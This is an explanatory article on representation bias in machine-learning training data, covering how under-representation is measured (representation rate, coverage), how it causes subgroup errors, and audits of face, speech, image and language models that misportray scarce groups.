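# Representation bias in training datasets: finding, measuring and correcting it

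## What representation bias is and how it is counted

Representation bias is a shortage of training examples from some part of the population that a machine-learning model will serve. The model learns rules from examples, such as patient records with their diagnoses or photographs with their captions, and applies those rules to new cases. If the examples include few people from a particular group, the model can learn little about what is particular to them, and it often does worse for them.

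Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, define representation bias as occurring when the sample under-represents some part of the population and the model then generalises badly to that part. Anyone with the dataset and a list of groups can count the under-representation, but detecting the poor generalisation requires testing the trained model. Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Representation Bias in Data*, study under-representation by itself and warn that it does not always lead to bad decisions.

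The target population is every person or case on which developers intend to use the model. (Suresh and Guttag call this the use population, and use "target population" for the pool from which developers draw their data.) A subgroup is a part of the target population whose members share one or more characteristics, whether or not anyone recorded them. A subgroup's population share, γ, is the fraction of the target population that belongs to it. Its allocation, α, is the fraction of the training examples that come from it.

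### How a dataset comes up short

Suresh and Guttag describe three ways a dataset can underrepresent some groups. One is that developers may sample carefully but from the wrong population. Data collected in Boston may not represent people in Indianapolis, or people in Boston thirty years later.

A subgroup can also have few records when the dataset matches the population it is meant to serve. Suppose a medical dataset is meant for adults aged 18 to 40, and 5% of them are pregnant. A random sample of 1,000 patients would include about 50 who are pregnant. Allocation would equal population share, both 0.05, but the model would have only about 50 records from which to learn how pregnant patients differ from the other 950. The 5% figure is illustrative, and Shahbazi and colleagues reuse it for adults aged 18 to 60. They add that a sample spread evenly over ages would still capture pregnant people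 unevenly, because a smaller proportion of people over 40 are pregnant.

The sampling method can also miss people. Records of an infectious disease may cover only patients ill enough to be brought in for screening. A survey of teenage drug use that reaches only high-school students leaves out dropouts. ImageNet has the same problem. Developers use its 1.2 million labelled photographs as if they represented all natural images, but about 45% come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag report that a classifier trained on ImageNet did significantly worse at recognising subjects such as bridegrooms when the photographs came from Pakistan or India.

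Each case needs a different remedy. The Boston team needs data from Indianapolis, the medical team needs more pregnant patients than random sampling would provide, and the disease modellers have to find people who never came to a clinic.

### Neighbouring kinds of bias

Historical bias arises when the data are accurate but the world they describe is the source of the harm. Measurement bias arises when the chosen measurement is less accurate for some groups, as when a factory counts errors at several sites but watches one more closely. Label bias is systematic error in the recorded answers for a subgroup, such as missed diagnoses.

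Suresh and Guttag illustrate historical bias with embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent its inputs. Inputs that the model treats as similar get similar lists, and in embeddings learned from ordinary text, "nurse" is close to words for women and "engineer" is close to words for men. Papers differ somewhat in how they separate the types of bias. Shahbazi and colleagues count historical bias among the causes of representation bias, and Suresh and Guttag classify missed diagnoses as measurement bias, while *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats underrepresentation and label bias as separate properties of a dataset.

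Suresh and Guttag use two imagined colleagues to show why the distinction matters in practice. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it improves. The other builds a model that rates job applicants and finds that it scores women low. He adds many more women to the data, but this doesn't help because his labels are human ratings that were unfair to women, and the ratings in the new records are unfair too.

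### How researchers score a model

To see whether the heart-attack model improved, its builder needs to test it on records it did not learn from. Developers therefore split their data into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which they hold back. In another of Suresh and Guttag's examples, 1,000 records are split into 600 for training, 300 for testing and 100 for choosing between versions of the model. A random test set has the same shortages as the full dataset. If 5% of the patients were pregnant, the test set would include about 15 of them, and a single mistake would change the measured accuracy for that subgroup by nearly seven percentage points. Public test sets can also have too few examples of some groups. Dark-skinned women make up 7.4% of the images in Adience and 4.4% in IJB-A, two common collections of faces. Suresh and Guttag argue that testing on these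 collections failed to show how badly commercial systems performed on dark-skinned women.

Accuracy is the fraction of cases that the model gets right. It can be misleading when the condition is rare, because if 2% of patients are ill, a model that clears everyone is 98% accurate. Medical work therefore relies on two other fractions. Sensitivity is the fraction of ill people whom the model flags, and specificity is the fraction of healthy people whom it clears. Most models produce a score, and somebody chooses the cut-off above which the model flags a person. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises this trade-off across all cut-offs. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and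 1 is a perfect ranking.

Any of these can look good on average while a subgroup fares badly. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring for students who are still learning English, writes the average error as a sum in which each group's own error counts in proportion to its population share:

average error = γ₁ × error₁ + γ₂ × error₂ + …

Suppose a model is 95% accurate for patients who are not pregnant and 60% accurate for those who are. If pregnant patients have a population share of 0.05, overall accuracy is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60%, or 93.25%, which few people would find alarming. Worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any listed subgroup, is 60%, but this measure depends on which subgroups someone thought to list.

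### Two meanings of "representative"

People usually ask for training data to be "representative". Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, call the term "foundational yet ambiguous", and statisticians were complaining about it by 1979. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, sorted its uses and found two that conflict.

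A dataset can be representative in two senses. In the first, it is a miniature of the population, with each subgroup's share of the data equal to its share of the population. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) measures departures from this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. In the second sense, a representative dataset has enough of every group, whatever their shares. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard call this Noah's Ark, since two of every animal would cover every species without matching their shares of the animal population. A dataset can also match population shares without having enough of every group. If 5% of a population is pregnant, a set of 200 patient records with ten pregnant patients has a divergence of zero, but ten records may be far too few.

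Dataset creators more often appeal to covering the variety in a population than to matching its proportions. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard examined 108 papers that introduced datasets in a special track of NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that 61% appealed to coverage and 14% to matching proportions.

They also tested how the choice of sample affects a simple model that predicts the logarithm of income, using US census records of 195,665 Californians. One training sample of 31,306 people matched the state's mix of age, sex and race. A broader sample of the same size included more people with unusual combinations of characteristics. On Californians held back for testing, the matching sample gave the lower mean squared error, 0.7915 against 0.8321. The broader sample gave the smaller gap between the distributions of predicted income for White people (62.2% of the data)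 and Native Americans (0.9%), 0.16 against 0.24. This gap is not an error rate, so the reduction does not prove that the model became more accurate for Native Americans. A stricter measure, which takes true income into account, was also lower with the broader sample, 0.0010 against 0.0017.

The order reversed when Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard applied the models outside California, to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico. The broad sample did better in 41 of the 50. A miniature represents only one place, and *Predictive Representativity* (2025), on skin-cancer detection, argues more generally that a perfect match to one population is no evidence about performance in another. The miniature suits a developer who wants the lowest average error on a population that will not change. Someone worried about small subgroups, or about use elsewhere, has more reason to prefer the broad sample, though Clemmensen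 and Kjærsgaard caution that their method finds a minority only if its members look unusual in the data.

### Representation rate and coverage

*Explanatory Debiasing* (2025) names two main measures of representation bias, both of which require only counting examples. One, the representation rate, is the size of the smallest subgroup in a dataset divided by the size of the largest. In *Data preprocessing to mitigate bias*, Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi (2019) define it through a threshold τ between 0 and 1. A dataset meets the threshold if nᵢ / nⱼ ≥ τ for every pair of subgroups i and j, where n is the number of examples in a subgroup. A threshold of 1 requires subgroups of equal size. For a looser standard, they cite the "80% rule" in US labour law, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.8. That rule compares the rates at which employers select people from different groups, so applying it to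 subgroup sizes is a convention. Celis and colleagues say the right value depends on the application.

Coverage depends on how many examples a group has, regardless of the size of other groups. In *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) count the examples that fit a description, such as "Hispanic, widowed", and call the description covered if the count reaches a set minimum. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard use "coverage" more loosely to mean breadth in general. The number of possible descriptions grows quickly with the number of attributes, so finding the uncovered ones is itself a search problem.

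Shahbazi and colleagues compare the two measures on a dataset of 1,000 records in which women are the smaller group. For a representation rate of 0.8, the number of women w must satisfy w / (1,000 − w) ≥ 0.8. That gives w ≥ 444.4, so the dataset needs at least 445 women. A coverage threshold of 100 needs only 100. The same arithmetic for the pregnant patients shows how the measures part company with each other and with the miniature:

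| Dataset | Pregnant | Not pregnant | Allocation (α) | Matches a 5% share? | Representation rate | Covered at 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.05 | No |
| Random sample of 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.05 | Yes |
| 1,000 records, chosen for balance | 445 | 555 | 0.445 | No | 0.80 | Yes |

Collecting ten times as much data leaves the representation rate unchanged but raises the number of pregnant patients well past the coverage threshold. A large enough dataset can therefore match its population and cover every subgroup in it, but its representation rate will be low if the population's groups differ greatly in size. For example, Shahbazi and colleagues report that about 7% of the US population is of Asian descent and 75% is White, so a sample that matches the population has a representation rate of at most roughly 0.09.

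They judge the representation rate to be the stronger guarantee and the harder one to meet. That judgment is reasonable for a dataset of adequate size, but a dataset of ten records, five from each of two groups, also gets a perfect score of 1, and it is too small to train a diagnostic model.

### Where the rules of thumb come from

Coverage requires a minimum number of records for each subgroup, but the definition does not specify that number. *Explanatory Debiasing* gives the example of a medical dataset with a threshold of 200, where a subgroup with 150 records has too few. Asudeh and colleagues leave the threshold to statistical analysis, but mention a rule of thumb of about 30 and a recommendation of 20 to 50 examples for each "minor subgroup". Shahbazi and colleagues repeat both figures.

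The range of 20 to 50 comes from Seymour Sudman's 1976 textbook on survey sampling. According to *Determining Sample Size* (2022), a guide for people who evaluate farm-advice programmes, Sudman advised that a survey comparing subgroups should have at least 100 respondents in each major subgroup and 20 to 50 in each minor one. Machine learning researchers adopted the range but left out the minimum of 100. They also left out the guide's warning, taken from Leslie Kish's sampling textbook, that skewed data may require a larger sample or a full census.

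The figure of 30 goes back to the central limit theorem, by which the average of a large enough sample follows a bell curve even if the individual values do not. The sample size needed depends on the data. Aziz, Nayem and Kibria (2025), in *Sample Size Requirements for the Central Limit Theorem for Skewed Distributions*, simulated thousands of samples and recorded the smallest size at which the averages passed two tests for a bell curve. A mildly lopsided distribution needed 15 observations, a strongly lopsided one from the same family needed 85, and one from another family needed 105.

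Both rules are for estimating a simple quantity such as an average or a proportion. A model has to learn how an answer depends on many inputs together, and neither rule accounts for how complicated that relation is or how much it differs between subgroups. Thirty can be too few even for checking results. According to *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), a paper on computer-generated survey respondents, thirty human respondents in a subgroup cannot support a strong claim of validity either way.

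Asudeh and colleagues found some support for a number in this region. They took records of 6,889 people from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, and trained a simple classifier on sex, age, race and marital status. It was 76% accurate overall, but less than 50% accurate for Hispanic women when the training data included none of them. Accuracy rose as the researchers added 20, 40, 60 and then 80 Hispanic women, with the gains slowing at about 40. However, the test group was 20 women, so one changed prediction moved the result by five points. Their other trial is evidence against any fixed number. The classifier was 39% accurate for women of "other" races and 59% accurate for men of "other" races when it had no training records from either group. Asudeh and colleagues suggest that the men resembled the rest of the data more closely.

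Shahbazi and colleagues show the same thing with a picture of a cat. They trained several models on sample points to predict whether a given spot lay on the cat or the background. When they removed the training points around one ear, the models drew the outline straight across the gap and missed 54% of the cat's points in that region, compared with less than 5% over the whole picture. When they instead removed the points from a patch that the outline did not cross, performance there differed from the rest of the picture by only about 4%.

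## How a shortage of examples turns into errors for a subgroup

The models in the cat experiment made errors when the missing patch was at the cat's ear, but not when it was far from the cat's outline. A classifier's decision boundary is the line where its answer changes, here from "cat" to "background". The points around the distant patch all had the same label, so filling the gap with that label gave the right answer. At the ear, the outline bends away from where the remaining points would place the boundary. When the experimenters put the ear's points back, missed detections there fell below 2%.

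Shahbazi and colleagues expect something similar of models that predict a number, where missing data should do the most damage in places where the number changes sharply. The researchers who ran the cat experiment also trained models to predict the altitude of roads in northern Denmark, and removed the training records from a small area where the altitude varies a lot. The mean squared error was close to zero overall but 714.8 inside that area, where it fell to 29 as they put records back. They did not test a flat area for comparison.

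For a subgroup of patients, the equivalent question is how much their illness differs from the pattern in everyone else's records. Nobody can answer that from the dataset alone, because the records needed to answer it are missing.

### Training on the average

Even when a dataset includes a subgroup's records, the usual way of training gives them little weight. Developers adjust a model to minimise its average error on the training examples, a method called empirical risk minimisation. This average is the weighted sum of group errors given earlier, but weighted by each group's allocation instead of its population share, so a group with a small allocation has little effect on it.

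If group A supplies 95% of the examples and group B supplies 5%, a change to the model that cuts A's error rate by one percentage point lowers the average error rate even if it raises B's by 18 points.

Suppose that half the patients in each group have a disease, and that in group A a certain symptom gives the right diagnosis 90% of the time. In group B the signal runs the other way. Patients with the symptom are usually healthy, and going by it gives the right diagnosis only 10% of the time. A model could use any of these rules:

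| Rule | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Average, 95% A and 5% B | Average, half A and half B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom means ill | 90% | 10% | 86% | 50% |
| Symptom means healthy | 10% | 90% | 14% | 50% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Symptom means ill in A, healthy in B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The last rule requires a feature that distinguishes the groups. Without one, training on the original data produces the first rule, which is right for 86% of patients (0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 10%).

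A developer who noticed the 10% might collect more patients from group B until the groups were equal in size. The symptom would then carry no information, because a patient who had it would be as likely to be healthy as ill. A model that estimates probabilities would give everyone a 50% chance of disease, and its diagnoses would be right half the time in both groups, which is no better than chance.

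If the records do include a feature that marks group B, the last rule becomes available. It has the highest average accuracy even in the original data, so ordinary training can find it if group B has enough examples to reveal the reversal and the model is flexible enough to express the rule. A simple scoring model that adds or subtracts points for each feature cannot express it, because it gives the symptom the same number of points in every patient.

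Real groups rarely differ this starkly. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) describes a milder case, in which a model predicts students' college performance from school records. Students in the majority hire tutors for the SAT (a US college admissions test), take it several times and report only their best score, while students in the minority do none of this. The same score therefore means different things in the two groups, and a model that cannot fit both will fit the majority because there are more of them.

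*Proxy Fairness* (2018) calls this effect the "tyranny of the majority". It lists too few samples from a group, a lack of useful features and an inflexible model as separate causes of unfairness. Spending a data budget on more records from group B would therefore not supply a missing feature.

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) makes a similar separation mathematically, for linear models and two groups. Each group has a model that would suit it best, and where the two differ, a shared model has to trade one group's error against the other's, even with unlimited data. The compromise can be lopsided. If a model must predict one number for everybody, and the best prediction is 10 for 90% of the population and 20 for the remaining 10%, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 11. It misses the majority's value by 1 and the minority's by 9, which gives squared errors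 of 1 and 81. Limited data adds a further loss, because developers can only estimate the best compromise, and their estimate will have a higher weighted error than the compromise itself.

### Too few examples to estimate from

That further loss tends to be worst for small groups. Even if the model has a feature that marks group B and is flexible enough to use it, it still has to learn from B's records which way the symptom points. In the example above, the reversal is so strong that five records would nearly always be enough, since at least three would point the right way 99% of the time. If reading the symptom in reverse were right for only 60% of group B, most of the five records would point the wrong way about 32% of the time, and the model would learn the wrong rule for the whole group. With 51 records, that risk would fall to about 7%.

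A diagnostic model has to estimate many such relations at once, some much weaker than this one. A small group benefits somewhat from other groups' records because groups share some patterns. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) therefore models a group's error as depending on both its own number of examples and the total across all groups.

Giving each scarce record more weight does not remove the problem. If group B makes up 5% of the population but 0.5% of the training data, a developer can count each of its records ten times, which restores the group's proper share of the average. But the estimate for group B still depends on the same few people, and any unusual patient among them also counts ten times. Rolf and colleagues note that when a group is severely underrepresented, such weights can make the estimated error vary widely from one sample to the next.

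These shortages are common in well-known image collections, even large ones. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) paired classes with visual concepts, such as a bird species with a wing colour, and scored how well the training images covered each pair. The score was below 0.05 for 26.9% of pairs in CelebA (celebrity photographs), 33.9% in Derm7pt (skin images) and 67.2% in CUB (bird photographs). Pairs with lower coverage tended to have weaker internal representations in the trained models, though this is only a correlation. Some of the gaps are probably harmless, since more than half the pairs in CUB had no training examples and many of those may be colours that the species never has.

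### Shortcuts that work for the majority

A model can also score well on most examples by relying on something that merely accompanies the right answer, which researchers call a spurious correlation or a shortcut. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of the CUB photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They then trained a neural network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so a model could go by the background alone and be right about 95% of the images. It would be wrong about every waterbird on land, but only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one.

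The network labelled every training image correctly, including those 56. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. It had apparently memorised the 56 exceptions without learning to recognise a gull in a bamboo forest. A developer who checked only the training results would have seen a perfect score for every group.

Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in two larger datasets. In CelebA, the network classified hair as blond or dark, and blond men were rare. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, it classified whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. Words such as "never" appear mostly in the contradictions, so a network can use them as a shortcut.

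| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 pairs with a negative word where one sentence follows from the other | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Adequate coverage did not prevent errors for a subgroup in CelebA. Every group has at least 1,387 training examples, far more than the usual coverage thresholds of 30 to 200, yet the network misclassified most blond men, its worst group. Blond men make up less than 1% of the training data, so learning to associate blond hair with women adds very little to the network's average error.

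Sagawa and colleagues also made memorising harder, by penalising large values inside the network or by stopping the training early. With a strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 35.7% on the training images and 21.3% on new ones, while average accuracy on new images was still 95.7%. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy on new images was 6.7%. Once the network could no longer fit every image, training it to keep the average error low led to errors on the exceptions, much as it did for group B.

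Developers could get far more out of the same 56 images by changing the goal of training. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains the network to minimise the error of whichever group currently has the highest error. With early stopping, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.0% on Waterbirds. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 91.4% for the method in a comparison. Some of the harm in the original network therefore came from training to minimise average error, and a developer could remove it without new photographs. But group DRO requires a group label for each training image, so it cannot protect a group that nobody has labelled.

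High accuracy on a group can also be fragile when a model has trained on only 56 images of it, because so few images can show only a limited number of kinds of bird, and a better training objective doesn't add more. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested several methods after changing the mix of species within the Waterbirds minority group. Most of them lost worst-group accuracy. One called PDE, which had done slightly better than the paper's own method on the original data, fell by about 34.7%.

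### Changing the sex ratio in chest X-rays

If a shortage of examples causes errors, changing who is in the training data should change whom the model misdiagnoses. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, using 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. They trained a network to detect 14 diseases, using training sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images came from women.

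Larrazabal and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 random splits and measured AUROC separately for male and female patients. Every split contained 48,568 images, with the same number of cases of each disease for men and women, so neither dataset size nor disease frequency could explain a difference between the sexes.

A network trained only on images of men did consistently worse on women than one trained only on images of women, and the reverse was true for men. Even when one sex supplied 25% of the training images, average performance for that sex across the diseases was significantly lower than with a balanced training set. The pattern also appeared in a second dataset, of 224,316 X-rays, and with two other network designs.

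The balanced sets had half as many women as the all-female ones, yet Larrazabal and colleagues found no significant difference in performance on women. The same was true for men. Images of one sex apparently made up for much of the shortage of images of the other. Balancing worked much better here than in the symptom example, where it made the model useless. One likely reason is that a chest X-ray shows some of the anatomical differences between men and women, so the network already had a feature that distinguished the groups.

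Because the experimenters chose the composition of the training data, this is better evidence of cause than any test of a finished product. It is a limited guide to clinical harm. AUROC does not show how many ill women the model would miss at the cut-off a hospital uses. Software extracted the disease labels in the main collection from radiologists' reports, so any mistakes in the reports or the extraction also affected the scores.

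### Face and speech products

Outside researchers usually cannot vary the training data of a commercial product, but they can test what it does. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify a face as male or female. Because existing test sets contained few darker-skinned women, they assembled a new one from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person's final skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as "darker".

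They ran the test in April and May 2017. The error rates were:

| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the test set but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the mistakes. An older test set could have hidden this. In IJB-A, one of the face collections that Suresh and Guttag criticised, 4.4% of the people are darker-skinned women and 59.4% are lighter-skinned men. If Microsoft's product had the same error rate for each group on a test set with that mix, the weighted sum would give an overall error of about 2.2%, roughly a third of the figure above.

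The European photographs tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained part of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the parliament has both lighter-skinned and darker-skinned members and its photographs are comparable in resolution to the European ones. Microsoft's product made no errors there on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women, so picture quality could not fully account for the gap.

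It is harder to say whether a shortage of training examples could account for this, because none of the companies disclosed its training data. *Gender Shades* suggests that darker skin may be associated with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as male or female, that were scarce in that data. This inference is reasonable, especially since few darker-skinned women appeared in the public collections of the time, but the audit could not test it.

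All three companies soon replaced their products, and a follow-up audit in August 2018 repeated the test. The error rate for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Error rates for lighter men did not rise, and overall error fell for all three companies. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates for darker women of 31.4% and 22.5%.

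According to Rolf and colleagues, the companies had collected more data for the groups their products served badly. This fits the scarcity explanation but doesn't prove it, because the companies didn't say what else they had changed in the new versions, and the auditors could not separate the effect of new data from that of new training methods. The improvement also applied to only one task. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found that those that check whether two photographs show the same person could wrongly match Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as White faces, depending on the algorithm.

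In 2020, Stanford researcher Koenecke and colleagues did a comparable audit of speech recognition. They ran 19.8 hours of recordings of 73 Black and 42 White speakers from five US cities through five commercial systems, matching the recordings on the speakers' age and gender. The word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, averaged 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for White speakers. Apple's system had the widest gap, 0.45 against 0.23, according to *Listen to me*, a news report on the study by Inverse.

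Average error rates understate how often a transcript was useless. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* describes a further test on thousands of samples, each about 15 seconds long. The systems got at least half the words wrong in more than 20% of the samples from Black speakers, but in less than 2% of those from White speakers.

The researchers narrowed down the cause further than the face audit had. They compared identical phrases spoken by Black and White people, and the gap was just as large. Differences in vocabulary or grammar could not explain that, so they traced the problem to the acoustic models, the components that interpret the sounds. Koenecke speculated that the companies had trained their systems mostly on White Americans' speech. The error rates are for the systems of that time, and those in *Gender Shades* are for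 products from 2017, so neither set is a guide to current products.

As with faces, a single error rate for a racial group hid a difference between men and women. The word error rate was 0.41 for Black men and 0.30 for Black women, while the rates for White men and women were closer together.

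## How text and image generators misportray groups that are scarce in their data

Many requests to a generator have no single right answer, so researchers can't count errors as they do for speech systems, where each recording has a correct transcript. A young white woman is a good result for the prompt "a person", and so is an old Kenyan man, so a problem shows only over many pictures. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) collected 3,200 photorealistic pictures from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using only neutral prompts such as "a person" and "someone". Face-analysis software classified 96% of the people as white, and it classified nobody in Gemini's 1,600 pictures as Black or Asian.

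### Erasure, stereotyping and flattening

Erasure means leaving out or playing down a group, or something that matters to it, such as its language or history. In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue that any claim of erasure requires comparing the output with a better one, which does less to continue an unwanted pattern such as a history of ignoring the group. The claim also depends on what information the output should reflect. A summary of a news article does not erase anyone's nationality if the article never mentioned it. But people may expect a general question-answering system to know about traditions described mostly in other languages, even if its developers trained it only on English. In that case, a shortage of training data does not excuse leaving those traditions out.

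Flattening means showing a varied group as uniform. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) treats stereotyping as a kind of flattening that uses familiar clichés. For example, a generator that put the same grey sofa in every Finnish living room would flatten Finland, while one that put snow outside every window would both flatten and stereotype it.

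### Whose text reaches the training data

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, most of it from the web. According to *Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023), such text comes overwhelmingly from wealthier people with internet access. Countries that share a language can also be unevenly represented. A random scrape of Portuguese text would be mostly Brazilian, with little from Angola or Mozambique.

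Developers then filter the text they have collected. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, audited C4, a cleaned scrape of the English-language web. C4's creators had dropped every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, originally drawn up to keep a search engine from suggesting them. About 31% of the dropped pages fell into largely sexual clusters, while others dealt with medicine, science or law. The filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those that mentioned race or ethnicity. Of the removed documents mentioning "gay" that the auditors read, 36% were neither offensive nor sexual.

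Most developers now use trained classifiers to judge quality, and these have similar biases. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) cites a finding that the quality filter for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 gave higher scores to text from wealthier, larger and more urban schools. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automated filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with White Americans.

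Filters explain only part of the shortage. Deas and colleagues estimate that African American English made up only 0.11% of C4's documents before filtering with the word list and 0.07% after. Across 12 open collections, its share ranged from 0.007% to 0.18%, except in one limited to educational text, where it was lower.

Even these figures are probably too high, since a classifier produced them. When three native speakers checked a sample from C4, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half the documents. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The readers thought 51% of the texts in filtered C4 that did contain such features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were companies' social-media posts imitating the dialect. A model trained on this material has few examples of how people speak the dialect and many caricatures of it, so scraping more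 similar text would not help much, though language datasets made by the speakers themselves might.

### From 70–30 to 100–0

A generator can also lose variety that its training data do contain. If 70% of a group's members answer yes to a survey question and 30% answer no, a model that always gives its most likely answer will answer yes for every simulated member. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that separate queries about the same group strongly favoured the most probable response, often with little or no variation.

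Scoring a model's accuracy against real individuals' answers rewards this behaviour. If 70% of a group would say yes, a model that always says yes is right for 70% of its members. A model that says yes at random 70% of the time matches the group's split but is right for only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) attributes flattening to the way models are trained. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that comes next, which the paper argues discourages a wide range of answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because cross-entropy also penalises overconfidence. In the survey example, the average penalty is lowest, at 0.61, when the model assigns probabilities of 70% and 30%, and rises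 to 1.39 when it assigns 99% and 1%. A model that had learned the group's answers well would therefore keep the 70–30 split in its probabilities. The split disappears if developers always take the top answer, or if later training changes the probabilities.

### Language models in place of people

Some researchers and companies use language models as cheap substitutes for survey respondents. This makes portrayal easier to measure, because real people can answer the same questions. Wang and colleagues compared 3,200 people in the United States with four models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models. The study covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. Each model was prompted to speak from the perspective of someone with a given identity, such as a woman living in America. The researchers collected 100 free-text responses for each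 identity from each source.

The researchers also asked people outside each group to answer as if they belonged to it, to test whether the models sounded more like members of the group or like outsiders imitating them. They used six measures of similarity on four models, giving 24 comparisons per question. When asked what it is like to have a given identity in America, the models came significantly closer to the outsiders in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote of "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

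White people had the most lopsided result, 23 of 24, though their writing is not scarce on the web. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans seldom mention their race, so text that does mention it often comes from somebody else. If so, the scarce text is what members write *as* members, and counting how much a group has written would not reveal the shortage. The effect also varied by task. On political questions, portrayals of White people were closer to those by outsiders in only 15 of 48 comparisons, and on judging whether a message was toxic, the researchers found no such effect for any group.

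Flattening was more general, with all four models giving less varied responses than people did on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the responses into five categories, 100 responses from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered about three.

### Newer models

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Llama 3 on a US survey and on World Values Survey data from 63 countries. They measured how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' answers about their confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. On gender roles, the figures were about 10% for people and 60–69% for models.

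Models that exaggerate differences between groups may do so because they flatten differences within them, although Chen and colleagues present the exaggeration as the opposite of flattening. Suppose two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 70% of the first group and 30% of the second say yes. Group membership explains 16% of the variation in their answers. If a model gives every member their group's most likely answer, everyone in the first group says yes, everyone in the second says no, and membership explains 100% of the variation.

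Because of this exaggeration, someone using the models to find the group with the strongest views would have picked the wrong group in 50–72% of cases, depending on the survey and model. The larger models were no better, and often exaggerated more than the smallest one.

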